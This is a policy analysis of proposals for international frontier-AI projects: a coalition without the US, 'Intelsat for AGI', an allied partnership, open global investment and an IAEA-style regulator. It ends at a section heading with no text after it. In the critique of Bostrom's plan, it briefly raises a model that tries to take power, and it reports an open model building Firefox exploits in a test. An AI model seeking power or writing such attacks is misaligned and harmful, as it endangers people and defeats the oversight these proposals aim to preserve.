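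Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have around 5% of the world's compute in 2031 and that the remaining countries, excluding the United States and China, will have another 11%. A partnership of all these countries would have about 16%. A realistic group of Europe, Canada, Australia and perhaps Japan and South Korea would probably have less than 10%.

However, a partnership would only need to match one leading laboratory, not the whole United States. Much of America's compute serves customers or belongs to companies that don't build frontier models, and Epoch AI finds that a lot of the world's AI compute is not used by the leading laboratories. Ten percent of the world's compute might well be enough if governments could direct it all to one project, but they can't, because most of those chips belong to companies with other plans for them.

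Abecassis and colleagues count on five of the EU's gigafactories being available by 2027, but Brookings expects the first to open only around mid-2028. The amount of compute the world adds each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so if a coalition bought the same amount every year, its share of new compute would fall by about 60% annually.

### What it would cost

Abecassis and colleagues project these costs for the developer at the frontier:

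| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

These estimates multiply xAI's 2025 costs by 2.4 a year for training and 1.9 a year for clusters, in line with past growth. The rows overlap because the cost of a training run includes part of the cost of the chips. Ten governments could buy the 2028 cluster for about $2 billion each. But the same growth rates give a $74 billion cluster and a $38 billion training run by 2030, so paying once would not keep the members at the frontier for long.

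The table's cost projections already look low. Leicht reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, to rent one xAI cluster. That is more than two and a half times the table's figure for buying the leading cluster in 2026. The table also leaves out salaries and most experiments. Abecassis and colleagues warn that their method is unreliable and that staying at the frontier would probably cost significantly more.

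Leicht, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, has tried to cost the whole project over four years:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips in fairly secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Cheap electricity, local payments and other ways to keep voters on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting compute until the data centres open | $25 billion |
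| Energy and the power grid | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents to help with early research | $3 billion |
| **Total** | **$486–511 billion** |

Leicht admits that his figures could be well off but thinks they have the right order of magnitude. His project's total cost is nearly fourteen times that of the Centre for Future Generations' European laboratory. It would cost about $125 billion a year, while five American companies may invest over $700 billion in 2026, according to Brookings.

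Abecassis and colleagues reply to such comparisons that DeepSeek and Mistral came close to the frontier with far less money. Leicht considers the well-known low cost figures for Chinese models misleading because they cover only the final training run. He is more convincing on this point, since the blueprint itself says that experiments and failed attempts raise the cost. A new method could lower the cost, but American laboratories are looking for one too and can test more ideas.

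### Researchers and data

Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues hope to "call home" many of them by offering good salaries and a project they can believe in.

The figure of 87 is accurate, but it overstates the talent available to such a project. It comes from Google Scholar's list of people who tag their work "machine learning", and it includes anyone who is from, or works in, a country other than the United States and China. It therefore counts both an Indian researcher who has spent twenty years in California and an American in Toronto. Some of the 87 may also come from countries that no one would invite to join. In addition, citations mostly reflect published papers, whereas frontier companies keep their most valuable techniques secret.

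Leicht would therefore recruit people who have recently worked at those companies and know the techniques. He budgets about $40 billion for 3,000 technical staff over four years, or $3.3 million per person per year, compared with an average of €500,000 in the plan for a European laboratory. He warns that laboratories increasingly keep secrets from their own employees, so this way of catching up may not remain available.

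The case for pooling data is weaker. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that most training data is already public, so American companies have it too. Members could jointly pay experts to label data, and their companies might contribute records that nobody else has. France and the University of Bristol are working on federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and passes on only what the model has learned. That could persuade a hospital or car factory to take part, but the factory's data will help more with robots than with a general-purpose model.

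### Members, votes and timing

The blueprint leaves the choice of members to the founders and gives no voting rule. It proposes a few core sites, fewer than the number of member states, with some computing spread more widely. Governments could contribute money, chips, data or people, and their rights to use the models could depend on how much they put in. Appointed managers would run the project under the members' oversight, with enough freedom to act quickly. Countries that didn't want full membership could join as research partners.

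Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia and keep membership open to Britain, Japan and South Korea, whose security ties to Washington make them less reliable members. Each government would commit most of its contribution irrevocably. Otherwise the United States could draw a member away halfway through the project by offering it data centres and guaranteed access to American models.

This is a real danger because many of the likely members, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, have already signed Pax Silica, a US initiative on AI supply chains. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported on in August, that says recipients cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. The letter was aimed mainly at China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which launched in July with 29 members, and Reuters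 could not establish whether the department would send it. But a joint frontier project could easily fit the letter's description too.

The blueprint has no detailed timetable. The partnership might begin with rented compute, then move to chips that its members own and host. It would run many small experiments alongside a few large training runs. It would focus on general-purpose models before trying to replace the rest of the AI supply chain. Leicht thinks a well-funded project might release a frontier model within two years of starting, if things go well.

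### The Airbus precedent

CERN gives the blueprint a model for sharing research, but its founders, unlike those of Airbus, never had to sell a product. French and German firms founded Airbus in December 1970 to build a passenger jet that could compete with American ones. A Spanish company joined the next year. Britain's government had pulled out of the project in 1969, and a British company became a full partner only in 1979. Governments lent much of the money for new aircraft on terms that tied repayment to sales.

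Each partner built part of the plane, and Airbus itself was responsible for selling it. Brookings attributes Airbus's success to this clear responsibility, along with real capital and customers who placed binding orders. It contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European attempt to connect cloud computing providers, which spent years on standards and pilot projects without any single organisation having to deliver a product. The blueprint's proposed partnership could turn out like either project, because it has an intended product but no organisation yet to build it.

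Leicht also borrows Airbus's approach to ownership. Governments would take the early risk and own the laboratory, and could later sell some of their shares. A rule against selling early would discourage members from leaving.

The members might also have to be patient. Airbus did not deliver more planes than Boeing in any year until 2003, 33 years after its founding. It had time to catch up because airlines keep planes for decades and wanted a second supplier, but an AI model that is a year late may have no buyers.

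Airbus also depended on the country it was competing with. Its first jet, the A300, used American engines, which General Electric was glad to sell. Nvidia would probably be just as glad to sell chips to a joint AI project, but the US government has already restricted exports of both chips and models. If it blocked chip sales to the partnership, there would be almost no other supplier.

### Could the members just download a model?

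Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these models lag behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. The best American open model was 177 days behind. Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

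So the blueprint's table is too hard on open models when it puts them more than six months behind. Elsewhere Abecassis and colleagues accept that the lag can be only three months, but they give four reasons for not relying on it:

- Licences can restrict what users may do. Meta's, for example, forbids most military uses.
- As open models become more dangerous, security agencies will press developers to stop publishing them.
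- Frontier AI has huge fixed costs and low running costs, which favours a few leaders whose advantage grows.
- Following close behind gets more expensive over time, especially once the best AI helps to build its successor.

The licensing problem seems manageable, since a developer that forbids a use cannot switch off a copy that a government already has. A more serious danger is that developers will stop publishing their models. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which the open model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Officials in Beijing as well as Washington could decide that the next such model should stay private. A country that relied on downloads would keep its old models but fall further behind each month.

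Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes that a coalition build an open model one or two steps behind the frontier, to keep the market competitive. Leicht sees little point in this. He argues that followers will find the best American systems hard to copy if the United States hides them, and that importing those systems is cheaper than building a model if it doesn't.

A joint project would mainly protect its members against a long cut-off during which nobody published good open models. The American order in June lasted about three weeks. A government with a slightly older model of its own could have kept its services running during that time, but it could have done the same with a downloaded open model for almost nothing.

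### Specialising in part of the supply chain

A country can also make itself hard to cut off by supplying something that AI companies need. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) gives the example of the Netherlands, home to ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan has TSMC, which makes almost all leading AI chips.

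Chatham House advises governments to choose one or two such strengths, block foreign takeovers of the companies involved, and trade what they supply for guaranteed access to advanced models. It regards Google's 2014 purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind as a warning. It also supports shared projects as a way for countries to gain bargaining power, but says the EU will not become a frontier leader.

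Brookings proposes specialising in AI for factories, robots and infrastructure, where American companies are less dominant. China is already strong in these areas and installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so Brookings recommends focusing on hospitals, power grids, railways and other places where buyers care who controls the system. Governments could create this market through their own purchasing. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, 200 times the public money on offer for gigafactories.

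Brookings expects a credible effort at this strategy to need several hundred billion dollars, in the same range as Leicht's frontier project. But the strategy can start small and produce something useful at each stage, while a frontier project that falls short may leave its members with a model no better than one they could have downloaded.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the best strategy depends on how fast AI improves and how much better the top models are than cheap alternatives. They find that controlling a supply chain bottleneck helps in almost every case. If progress is slow and cheap models are nearly as good, a country may gain more by using AI well than by building it. Leicht and Ball (2026) recommend roughly this approach in *The Race Worth Winning*.

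Leverage over the supply chain has limits too. American export rules already cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with US technology. Refusing to sell new machines would not affect the chips American companies already have, and the seller would lose revenue immediately. Brookings advises against using these supply chain positions as threats. Leicht would use them to keep the joint project supplied with chips, but a threat made for that purpose is harder to use again to get access to American models.

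The joint project's members could not count on getting chips unless they had something the United States needs, so the project depends on the strategy of building leverage, which is supposed to be its rival. It makes sense to build that leverage first and then decide whether to spend $500 billion. Only countries that think they must have frontier AI and expect to lose access to everyone else's have no viable alternative to partnership.

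### Would another developer make the race worse?

Abecassis and colleagues argue that the partnership would improve how others behave. It would make reliable and ethical AI one of its goals and compete for researchers who care about safety, which could encourage the kind of "race to the top" that Amodei describes. Its members would also have more influence over international rules, because countries with frontier AI are harder to leave out of negotiations.

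The risks are easier to quantify. One case in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues assumes that teams know nothing about anyone's capability and sets the importance of skill at 2. Adding a third team then raises the risk of disaster from 0 to 33% if every team sees losing as just as bad as a disaster. If they see losing as half as bad, the risk stays at 0. A newcomer on good terms with the leaders would therefore do much less harm, but countries would found this partnership because they had stopped trusting the leaders. Like a European laboratory, the project would add less danger if it stayed far behind.

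A successful project would also make it harder to slow AI development, because it could shorten the lead that gives American companies time to be careful. An agreement between the United States and China to limit training would need the project's member countries to join, and they might be reluctant when they had just asked their taxpayers for hundreds of billions of dollars to catch up.

The founders could reduce this danger by promising from the start to observe any limits that the United States and China accept and by letting both countries send inspectors. The blueprint commits the partnership to responsible development but includes no such promise. The founders would give up little by making it while the project had no frontier model to restrict.

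Countries outside the frontier AI race can help govern AI in ways that competitors can't. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for research proposals, suggests that they could evaluate models independently and act as neutral monitors of whether others are keeping an agreement. China might accept a Canadian or Swiss inspector in one of its data centres today, but it would have much more reason to refuse if the inspector's government were building a rival model and could use what the inspector learned.

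## A joint project led by the United States and modelled on Intelsat

A frontier project without the United States would struggle to get chips. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, proposes a project that the United States mostly controls, while its allies share the biggest decisions. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), giving allies influence over only a few decisions would secure most of the benefits of an international project without slowing it down with bureaucracy.

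### How Intelsat began

In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President John F. Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. The country trailed the Soviet Union overall but led in communications satellites. In May, Kennedy proposed a Moon landing and a global satellite network to Congress, as MacAskill and Rose Hadshar recount in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

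The likely alternative to Intelsat was a private monopoly. AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, had told regulators in 1960 that it planned its own satellite system. The satellites would fly at medium altitude and move across the sky, so the system would need many of them, as well as expensive ground stations. Most telephone traffic ran between America and Europe, and AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries. Kennedy's government wanted to reach those countries to keep them from becoming communist. It came to prefer satellites that stay above one spot on the equator and work with simpler ground stations.

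In August 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to build the network with other countries. The president chose three of its 15 directors. Two years later the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that founded Intelsat. Intelsat owned the satellites, COMSAT managed the system, and other companies competed for the contracts to build it. Members put in capital and paid for what they used. In return they got satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to the technology.

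The United States could have built the satellite network alone. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors in June 1964 and had ordered the first satellite before anyone signed the Intelsat agreements. That satellite, Early Bird, launched in April 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every continent, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

### The falling American share

Votes depended on how much each country used the system, which officials first estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share to just over 60%. New members could together hold no more than 17%, so the United States kept more than half the votes while the interim agreements lasted.

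On fourteen important kinds of decision, the United States needed the support of other members holding 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For budgets, contracts and a few other matters, this requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

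The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, realised that they lacked the technology, and settled for the best deal they could get, which included a promise to renegotiate. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, ended COMSAT's management by 1979 and set up a procedure for approving separate regional systems.

Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, partly because the United States controlled the rockets and, from 1965, refused to launch rival communications satellites. When France and Germany needed an American rocket for their Symphonie satellite in 1974, the United States allowed only experimental use, and Europe built its own launcher, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. Intersputnik, a Soviet rival, stayed small. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much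 of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

The United States shared control of a strategic technology that it could have kept to itself. But it gave up its majority only after the network was running and most of the important choices had been made.

### Why Intelsat rather than CERN?

Forethought expects people to use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. If so, the members of a joint project would need rules about profits, contracts and customers. Intelsat had such rules, whereas CERN's members share discoveries that nobody can sell. Intelsat also gave the technological leader the most votes. CERN gives each state one vote, so under its rule two small countries could outvote the United States, which would presumably never join on those terms.

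Intelsat's founders also moved quickly, going from an American law to a signed agreement in two years by starting with a small group and postponing their hardest disagreements.

Intelsat is a weaker precedent for handling military uses. Armed forces had their own classified satellites, so sharing the civilian network revealed few secrets. Military and civilian uses of AGI are harder to separate, because a model that can run a company's logistics can probably run an army's. Forethought accepts that this makes a joint project harder and suggests giving full technical access only to a small group of founders.

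The allies also have more to bargain with than they did in 1964, when the United States needed their consent to use radio frequencies and build ground stations but did not need their technology. Today it depends on ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan for advanced chips. However, Forethought notes that negotiations between more equal parties may take longer.

Intelsat's promise to renegotiate would transfer to an AGI project less well than any other part of the model. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could accept poor terms and wait for better ones. AGI might make the lead grow. A country that has AGI and all the chips it needs has little reason to offer its allies a better deal, so the allies would have to get their safeguards into the first agreement.

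### What MacAskill proposes

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains MacAskill's full plan, including a draft treaty. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people can do, and more cheaply. The project would build AGI and then superintelligence.

The project would have nine founding countries. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join because the chip supply chain depends on their companies. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its importance to that supply chain, to make Chinese participation more likely. Taiwan, China and any other country could buy shares later. Large companies could also buy shares, but they would get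 no votes.

Members would ban frontier training outside the project. In the draft treaty, the ban covers any training run above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, ten times the threshold Belfield uses for domestic licensing. A developer could exceed the treaty's limit only if the project approved and inspectors could check that the model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. MacAskill would like outside developers to keep working on safer capabilities, such as forecasting, but he is unsure whether this is technically feasible. It looks difficult, since a model that is good at programming and mathematics already has most of the skills of an AI researcher.

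Like Intelsat, the project would hire companies to do the technical work. Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind might win the contract, and the project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill admits that this would bring AGI sooner, which is strange in a plan meant to reduce risk. He argues that a project far ahead of everyone else could stop for months at the most dangerous point. He would accept earlier AGI in exchange for more control later, which works only if the project keeps its lead and its managers do stop.

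Countries that stay outside can still be "in good standing" if they verifiably refrain from large training runs and don't attack members. In return they would receive:

- cheap but restricted access to the project's models
- the right to trade in AI products
- a share of the profits
- a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty

Non-members would lose all AI-related trade with the project's members. The arrangement would be interim, as Intelsat's was. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of reaching AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

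### Who could pass or block a decision

The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. The project would reserve 10% for countries in good standing and sell the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, but only countries could vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as releasing model weights or setting the values the AI should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

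MacAskill does not work out what these rules imply. The following figures are a new calculation from his numbers, not part of his proposal.

| Share of votes | If all equity votes | If companies hold the 23% | If the reserved 10% has no vote either |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 67.5% | 77.6% |
| Eight other founders | 15% | 19.5% | 22.4% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | 13% | 0% |
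| Buyers of the 23% | 23% | 0% | 0% |

The United States wins every ordinary vote alone, no matter who buys the shares. It can also block any major decision, because the rest of the world never holds more than 48%.

Passing a major decision is harder. If all equity is voted, the United States is about 15 percentage points short of the two-thirds needed. The nine founders together have 67%, a third of a percentage point more than they need, so outsiders cannot block a decision on which all the founders agree. If one founder with an average share objects, the others need support from outside the group.

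If companies buy the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity carries votes. The United States holds 52 of those 77 points, or 67.5% of the votes, so it meets the two-thirds requirement by itself, and the founders' rule is the only remaining check.

Other countries could prevent this quite cheaply by buying slightly more than one of the 23 points. But the project sells those points in stages. If unsold shares carry no votes, the United States would also have 67.5% of the votes on the first day, when members might be choosing a developer and setting the AI's values.

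Only countries with more than 1% of the investment get a seat on the board, so it is unclear whether a country that received its shares for free, and has therefore invested nothing, can get one. The last column of the table covers this ambiguity.

Under the founders' rule, the United States needs the support of five of the other eight founders. If the rest of the Five Eyes agree, it has to persuade only one of the four chip countries. Those four can block a decision if they stay united, but Germany, Japan and South Korea all host large American military bases and would be under pressure to give way. Even so, the rule is a stronger check on the United States than Intelsat's, which let it overrule Europe on budgets with the votes of three friendly countries.

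The draft treaty omits the founders' rule and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. If companies held the 23%, Washington alone could therefore release the weights, declare a country not in good standing or amend the treaty. This may be an oversight, as MacAskill describes the draft as almost certainly wrong in its specifics, but allies would have to insist on correcting it. They could also ask that major decisions require two-thirds of all equity, including non-voting shares, so that the United States would always need other shareholders' support.

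### Would kill switches bind the United States?

Votes matter only if the United States accepts the result. MacAskill worries that the United States might take over the data centres once they have produced AGI. He therefore proposes placing half of the computing power in other founders' territory, giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches, and dividing the encrypted model weights among the founders.

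He does not specify whether one country could use the switch alone. If it could, a single hacked or reckless government could shut down the project. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a version that avoids this. Each country holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends the data centres a signed message, and the chips keep running only while enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, the project would stop if six or more countries withheld theirs.

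The project could divide the weights in a similar way, by encrypting them and splitting the key so that any six founders can recover it but five learn nothing about it. In the standard method for two people, a straight line crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, and each person gets one point on the line. Together the points determine the line and therefore the secret, but one point alone is consistent with every possible secret. Requiring six people means using a curve that takes six points to determine.

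Encrypting the model would not fully protect it, because it has to be decrypted to run. Chips in an American data centre would need a usable copy, which the United States could try to extract using its physical access to the machines. It could also remove the switches from its half of the chips, or secretly build data centres without them. Keeping half the computing power abroad is a cruder safeguard but perhaps a better one, because the host country can cut the electricity, although the United States would still have the other half.

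MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept the switches. Under a milder alternative, each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own.

The allies have some reason to worry, given Britain's experience with the atomic bomb. In 1943 Britain merged its bomb programme with the American one, and Franklin Roosevelt promised Winston Churchill that neither country would use the bomb without the other's consent. Three years later Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from the technology. Britain had already handed over its research and its scientists, and had nothing left to withhold. Kill switches would give allies some leverage, especially in a slow dispute in which the United States still needed the foreign data centres. They would do much less against a sudden seizure by a government that already had AGI.

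### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield would not give allies a formal vote. His "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership", the last of the four institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is modelled mainly on the F-35 fighter jet programme. Lockheed Martin built the plane with subcontractors from several countries, and allies joined the programme in three tiers. Those that paid more got more technology, more of the contracts and earlier access.

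The partnership would start by committing to buy the next generation of chips, then train one frontier model as a pilot. If that went well, the members would pay for a larger cluster and a larger model, and repeat this every year or two. Eventually the partnership would absorb the remaining companies' frontier work. No law would ban companies from competing, but chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, or only to the partnership. Companies would get the older chips once the partnership had finished with them.

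Members could use the finished models over the internet. Alternatively, the partnership could send the weights to licensed organisations in each country, much as an enrichment plant ships low-enriched uranium to power stations. Inspectors would check that nobody copied the weights or retrained the model for something dangerous.

Belfield ranks this partnership against private companies and a purely national project on seven qualities. He places it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse, behind a national project for security, and last for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and the one for misuse is hard to reconcile with the rest of his plan. He credits the partnership with having several decision-makers, yet he expects the American government to make the decisions after consulting its partners.

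He answers that allies could complain and eventually leave, so Washington would have to keep most of them more or less content. But under his plan the computing clusters would all be in the United States, so an ally that left after paying for them would take very little with it. Turkey helped fund the F-35 for years, but the United States expelled it from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system, and Turkey never got its planes.

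### Leaving AGI to companies that anyone can own

Bostrom, who wrote *Racing to the Precipice* with Armstrong and Shulman, proposes an Open Global Investment model instead of a joint organisation. One or more companies would build AGI, people and governments around the world would buy shares in them, and the host government would regulate the companies. He thinks property law is older and more reliable than any institution governments might invent for AGI, and that the model can start right away because the world is already close to it. The world has moved closer to the model since he wrote in 2025, because Anthropic has now sold shares to the public.

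A company might issue several classes of shares. In Bostrom's illustration, an ordinary share carries one vote, a second class carries 10 and a third carries 1,000. Anyone could buy ordinary shares, while the others might go only to citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI. He would let even rival governments invest, perhaps up to 20% of the company each.

The main danger for foreign shareholders is that the host government seizes the company. To guard against this, Bostrom suggests treaties and public pledges, data centres spread over several countries, and the kill switches described above. He also argues that if rich and influential Americans own shares, they will fight a seizure because it would cost them money.

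He argues that his model is fairer than it looks. A purely American project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything, he estimates global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92 and an American national project at 0.96. Both figures indicate extreme inequality, and the comparison covers ownership more than control. If a company issues 900 million ordinary shares with one vote each and one million shares with 1,000 votes each, the owners of those million shares have about 0.1% of the equity and 53% of the votes.

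Critics make three main complaints about Bostrom's plan:

- **It rewards the wrong people.** Founders and early investors would grow enormously rich from work that, in the critics' view, endangered everyone. Bostrom replies that they followed the existing rules, that blame is a better response than confiscation, and that governments could still tax very large gains more heavily.
- **Foreigners cannot trust American promises.** Bostrom points out that they still lend to the US government at fairly normal interest rates. That is reassuring about bonds, but repaying a bond costs Washington far less than sharing control of AGI would.
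- **It does nothing about an AI that tries to take power.** Bostrom agrees that it does not address this directly, but notes that both the company and the government could stop a dangerous model, whereas only the government could in a national project.

The third reply is weakest if there are several companies, because a company that stops would lose to one that doesn't. Bostrom describes a version in which the government helps a single company by hindering its rivals. That company would have much the same monopoly as MacAskill's project, with shareholders in place of founding governments.

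| | Intelsat for AGI | Allied partnership | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds AGI | Companies under contract | Governments and companies together | One or more companies |
| Who decides | Members, with an American majority | The US government, after consulting allies | The company, within the host country's laws |
| Who pays | Member governments and investors | Governments and companies | Mostly private investors |
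| Other frontier projects | Members ban them | They gradually lose access to the best chips | Allowed, unless the government backs a single company |
| China | Can buy shares | Excluded | Can buy shares |

### Why would Washington share control?

MacAskill's first argument is that a joint project would save the United States money. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, far more than the growth rates of Abecassis and colleagues imply, though he may be including data centres and power supply. Since the countries in good standing get their 10% for free, the United States would pay 52 of every 90 dollars, or 58%. Allies and investors would pay the other $420 billion of a trillion-dollar project. However, investors might provide that much without a treaty, given what American companies already spend.

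Access to chips is a better argument for a joint project. A treaty could give the project priority for ASML's machines, persuade suppliers to expand production, and keep the machines and the suppliers' products from countries outside the agreement. The United States would also find it easier to recruit foreign researchers, who might not want to help one country dominate the rest.

MacAskill also lists threats that allies could make. They could refuse to sell chipmaking equipment, sell it to China instead, close their markets to American AI or start their own project. He even mentions cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. He acknowledges that many of these are very unlikely today but thinks that governments would act differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all their power.

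Timing is an obstacle to MacAskill's proposal. Allies have the most leverage now, while the United States still needs a steady supply of new chips, but now is also when American leaders have the least reason to take AGI seriously enough to share it. By the time they do, the United States may own enough chips to build AGI alone. MacAskill thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as just another very important technology, like electricity, than to expect an explosion in its capabilities.

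Kennedy's government wanted poorer countries to use an American-led network instead of a Soviet one, and that motive may be a better guide than any threat. China now offers those countries free models and a World AI Cooperation Organization. Offering them the benefits of good standing would be an attractive American response. The current administration seems far from making that offer. It has rejected global governance of AI, and in June it cut off its allies' access to Anthropic's best models.

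### How would China respond?

China could join MacAskill's project, but it would get very little control. Even if it bought all the available shares (23%) and won over every country in good standing, it would narrowly fail to block a united group of founders. If it stayed out, it would have to give up large training runs and rely on the members' promise to respect its sovereignty. The founders would decide whether China was complying with the agreement.

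The Soviet Union faced a milder version of this offer and founded Intersputnik instead. That didn't harm Intelsat, since a second telephone network isn't dangerous, but a second AGI project might be. The plan would leave two main competitors, one of them building much larger models than before and openly trying to get decisively ahead. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, two competitors are usually safer than five, but the risk stays high if they are hostile and know each other's capabilities.

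Belfield excludes China because he considers the risk of espionage too high, but he thinks China would find his partnership less threatening than a project run by the United States alone. A president would find it hard to plan a surprise attack if several allies and companies had to go along with it. The partners would also have to tell each other when training runs would start and how much compute they would use, and they could share some of this information with China, along with edited safety assessments. This is plausible, although a Chinese general might see an alliance of all his rivals as a bigger threat than an American project.

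Bostrom expects China to keep its own AI projects even if it can buy American shares. Owning shares might make China slightly less desperate to win the race. The shares would matter more if everyone came to believe racing was extremely dangerous, because China could then stop and still own part of the result. At present, a US government committee can block foreign investments on security grounds, and it would surely object to a 20% Chinese stake in a frontier AI company.

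### Bureaucracy, leaks and power

International projects are often slow, and the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns. To avoid this, MacAskill proposes letting the United States settle everyday questions alone and leaving the engineering to companies. That should work reasonably well, as it did for Intelsat. The negotiations may cause a longer delay. If governments began today and matched Intelsat's pace, they would sign an agreement in late 2028 and still have to build the data centres.

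More members also mean more people who could leak secrets. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggested that this alone might make such a project undesirable. In reply, Forethought proposed limiting the membership, requiring strict security from every contractor and sharing only encrypted pieces of the weights. It added that member countries would have less reason to build and publish their own models.

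Protecting the project against a hostile state would also make it a less pleasant place to work. Belfield describes staff working in cramped, windowless rooms without personal phones, answering questions about their finances and sex lives, and needing permission to travel abroad. Many AI researchers would rather work elsewhere, though the members' ban on outside frontier training would leave them few places to go.

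*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), also published by Forethought, tentatively concludes that centralising Western AGI development would be bad because it would concentrate power. MacAskill shares some of this concern but still tentatively prefers an international project to the alternatives he considers feasible. He has become less sure of this preference, partly because companies may have good commercial reasons to make their AI safe.

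His plan is clearly better than a purely national project if the United States is going to merge its AI companies anyway, because five allies would have to approve the most dangerous steps. It is harder to recommend to a country that still has several competing companies and could regulate them. The merger would end that competition at once, but the safeguards against American control would depend on a founders' rule missing from the draft treaty and on switches nobody has built yet.

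## An international regulator modelled on the nuclear inspectorate

An international regulator would let companies and governments keep competing to build AI, but check that they all follow the same rules. MacAskill's joint project, by contrast, would ban most frontier training outside the project. The usual model for a regulator is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants around the world.

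### How the IAEA works

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957. Its statute requires it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help is not used for military purposes. So it helps poorer countries set up radiotherapy clinics and breed better crops, and it also sends inspectors. By 2024 it had 178 member countries.

Much of the IAEA's authority to inspect comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and created two classes of member. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 and may keep them, though they promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and accepts inspections in return for a right to civilian nuclear technology. Article III of the treaty bars members from exporting nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to non-nuclear-weapon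 states unless IAEA safeguards cover the material.

Safeguards resemble an audit:

- The country signs a safeguards agreement and declares all its nuclear material and the plants that hold it.
- It keeps accounts of every gain, loss and transfer.
- Inspectors weigh and sample the material, compare it with the accounts, and leave seals and cameras that show whether anyone has interfered between visits.
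- If something is badly wrong, the agency's 35-country Board of Governors can find the country non-compliant and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The agency also specifies how much missing material matters. For plutonium the figure is 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a first bomb. Inspectors aim to notice the loss of usable plutonium within a month, because a country might need only weeks to turn it into a weapon.

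For decades inspectors mostly saw what countries chose to declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places, sometimes at a day's notice. Most countries have accepted it, but it is voluntary.

The last step, from detection to punishment, is slow. Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz became public in August 2002, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. The agency reported North Korea to the Council in 1993. North Korea left the treaty ten years later and tested a bomb in 2006.

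### Belfield's agency and chips agreement

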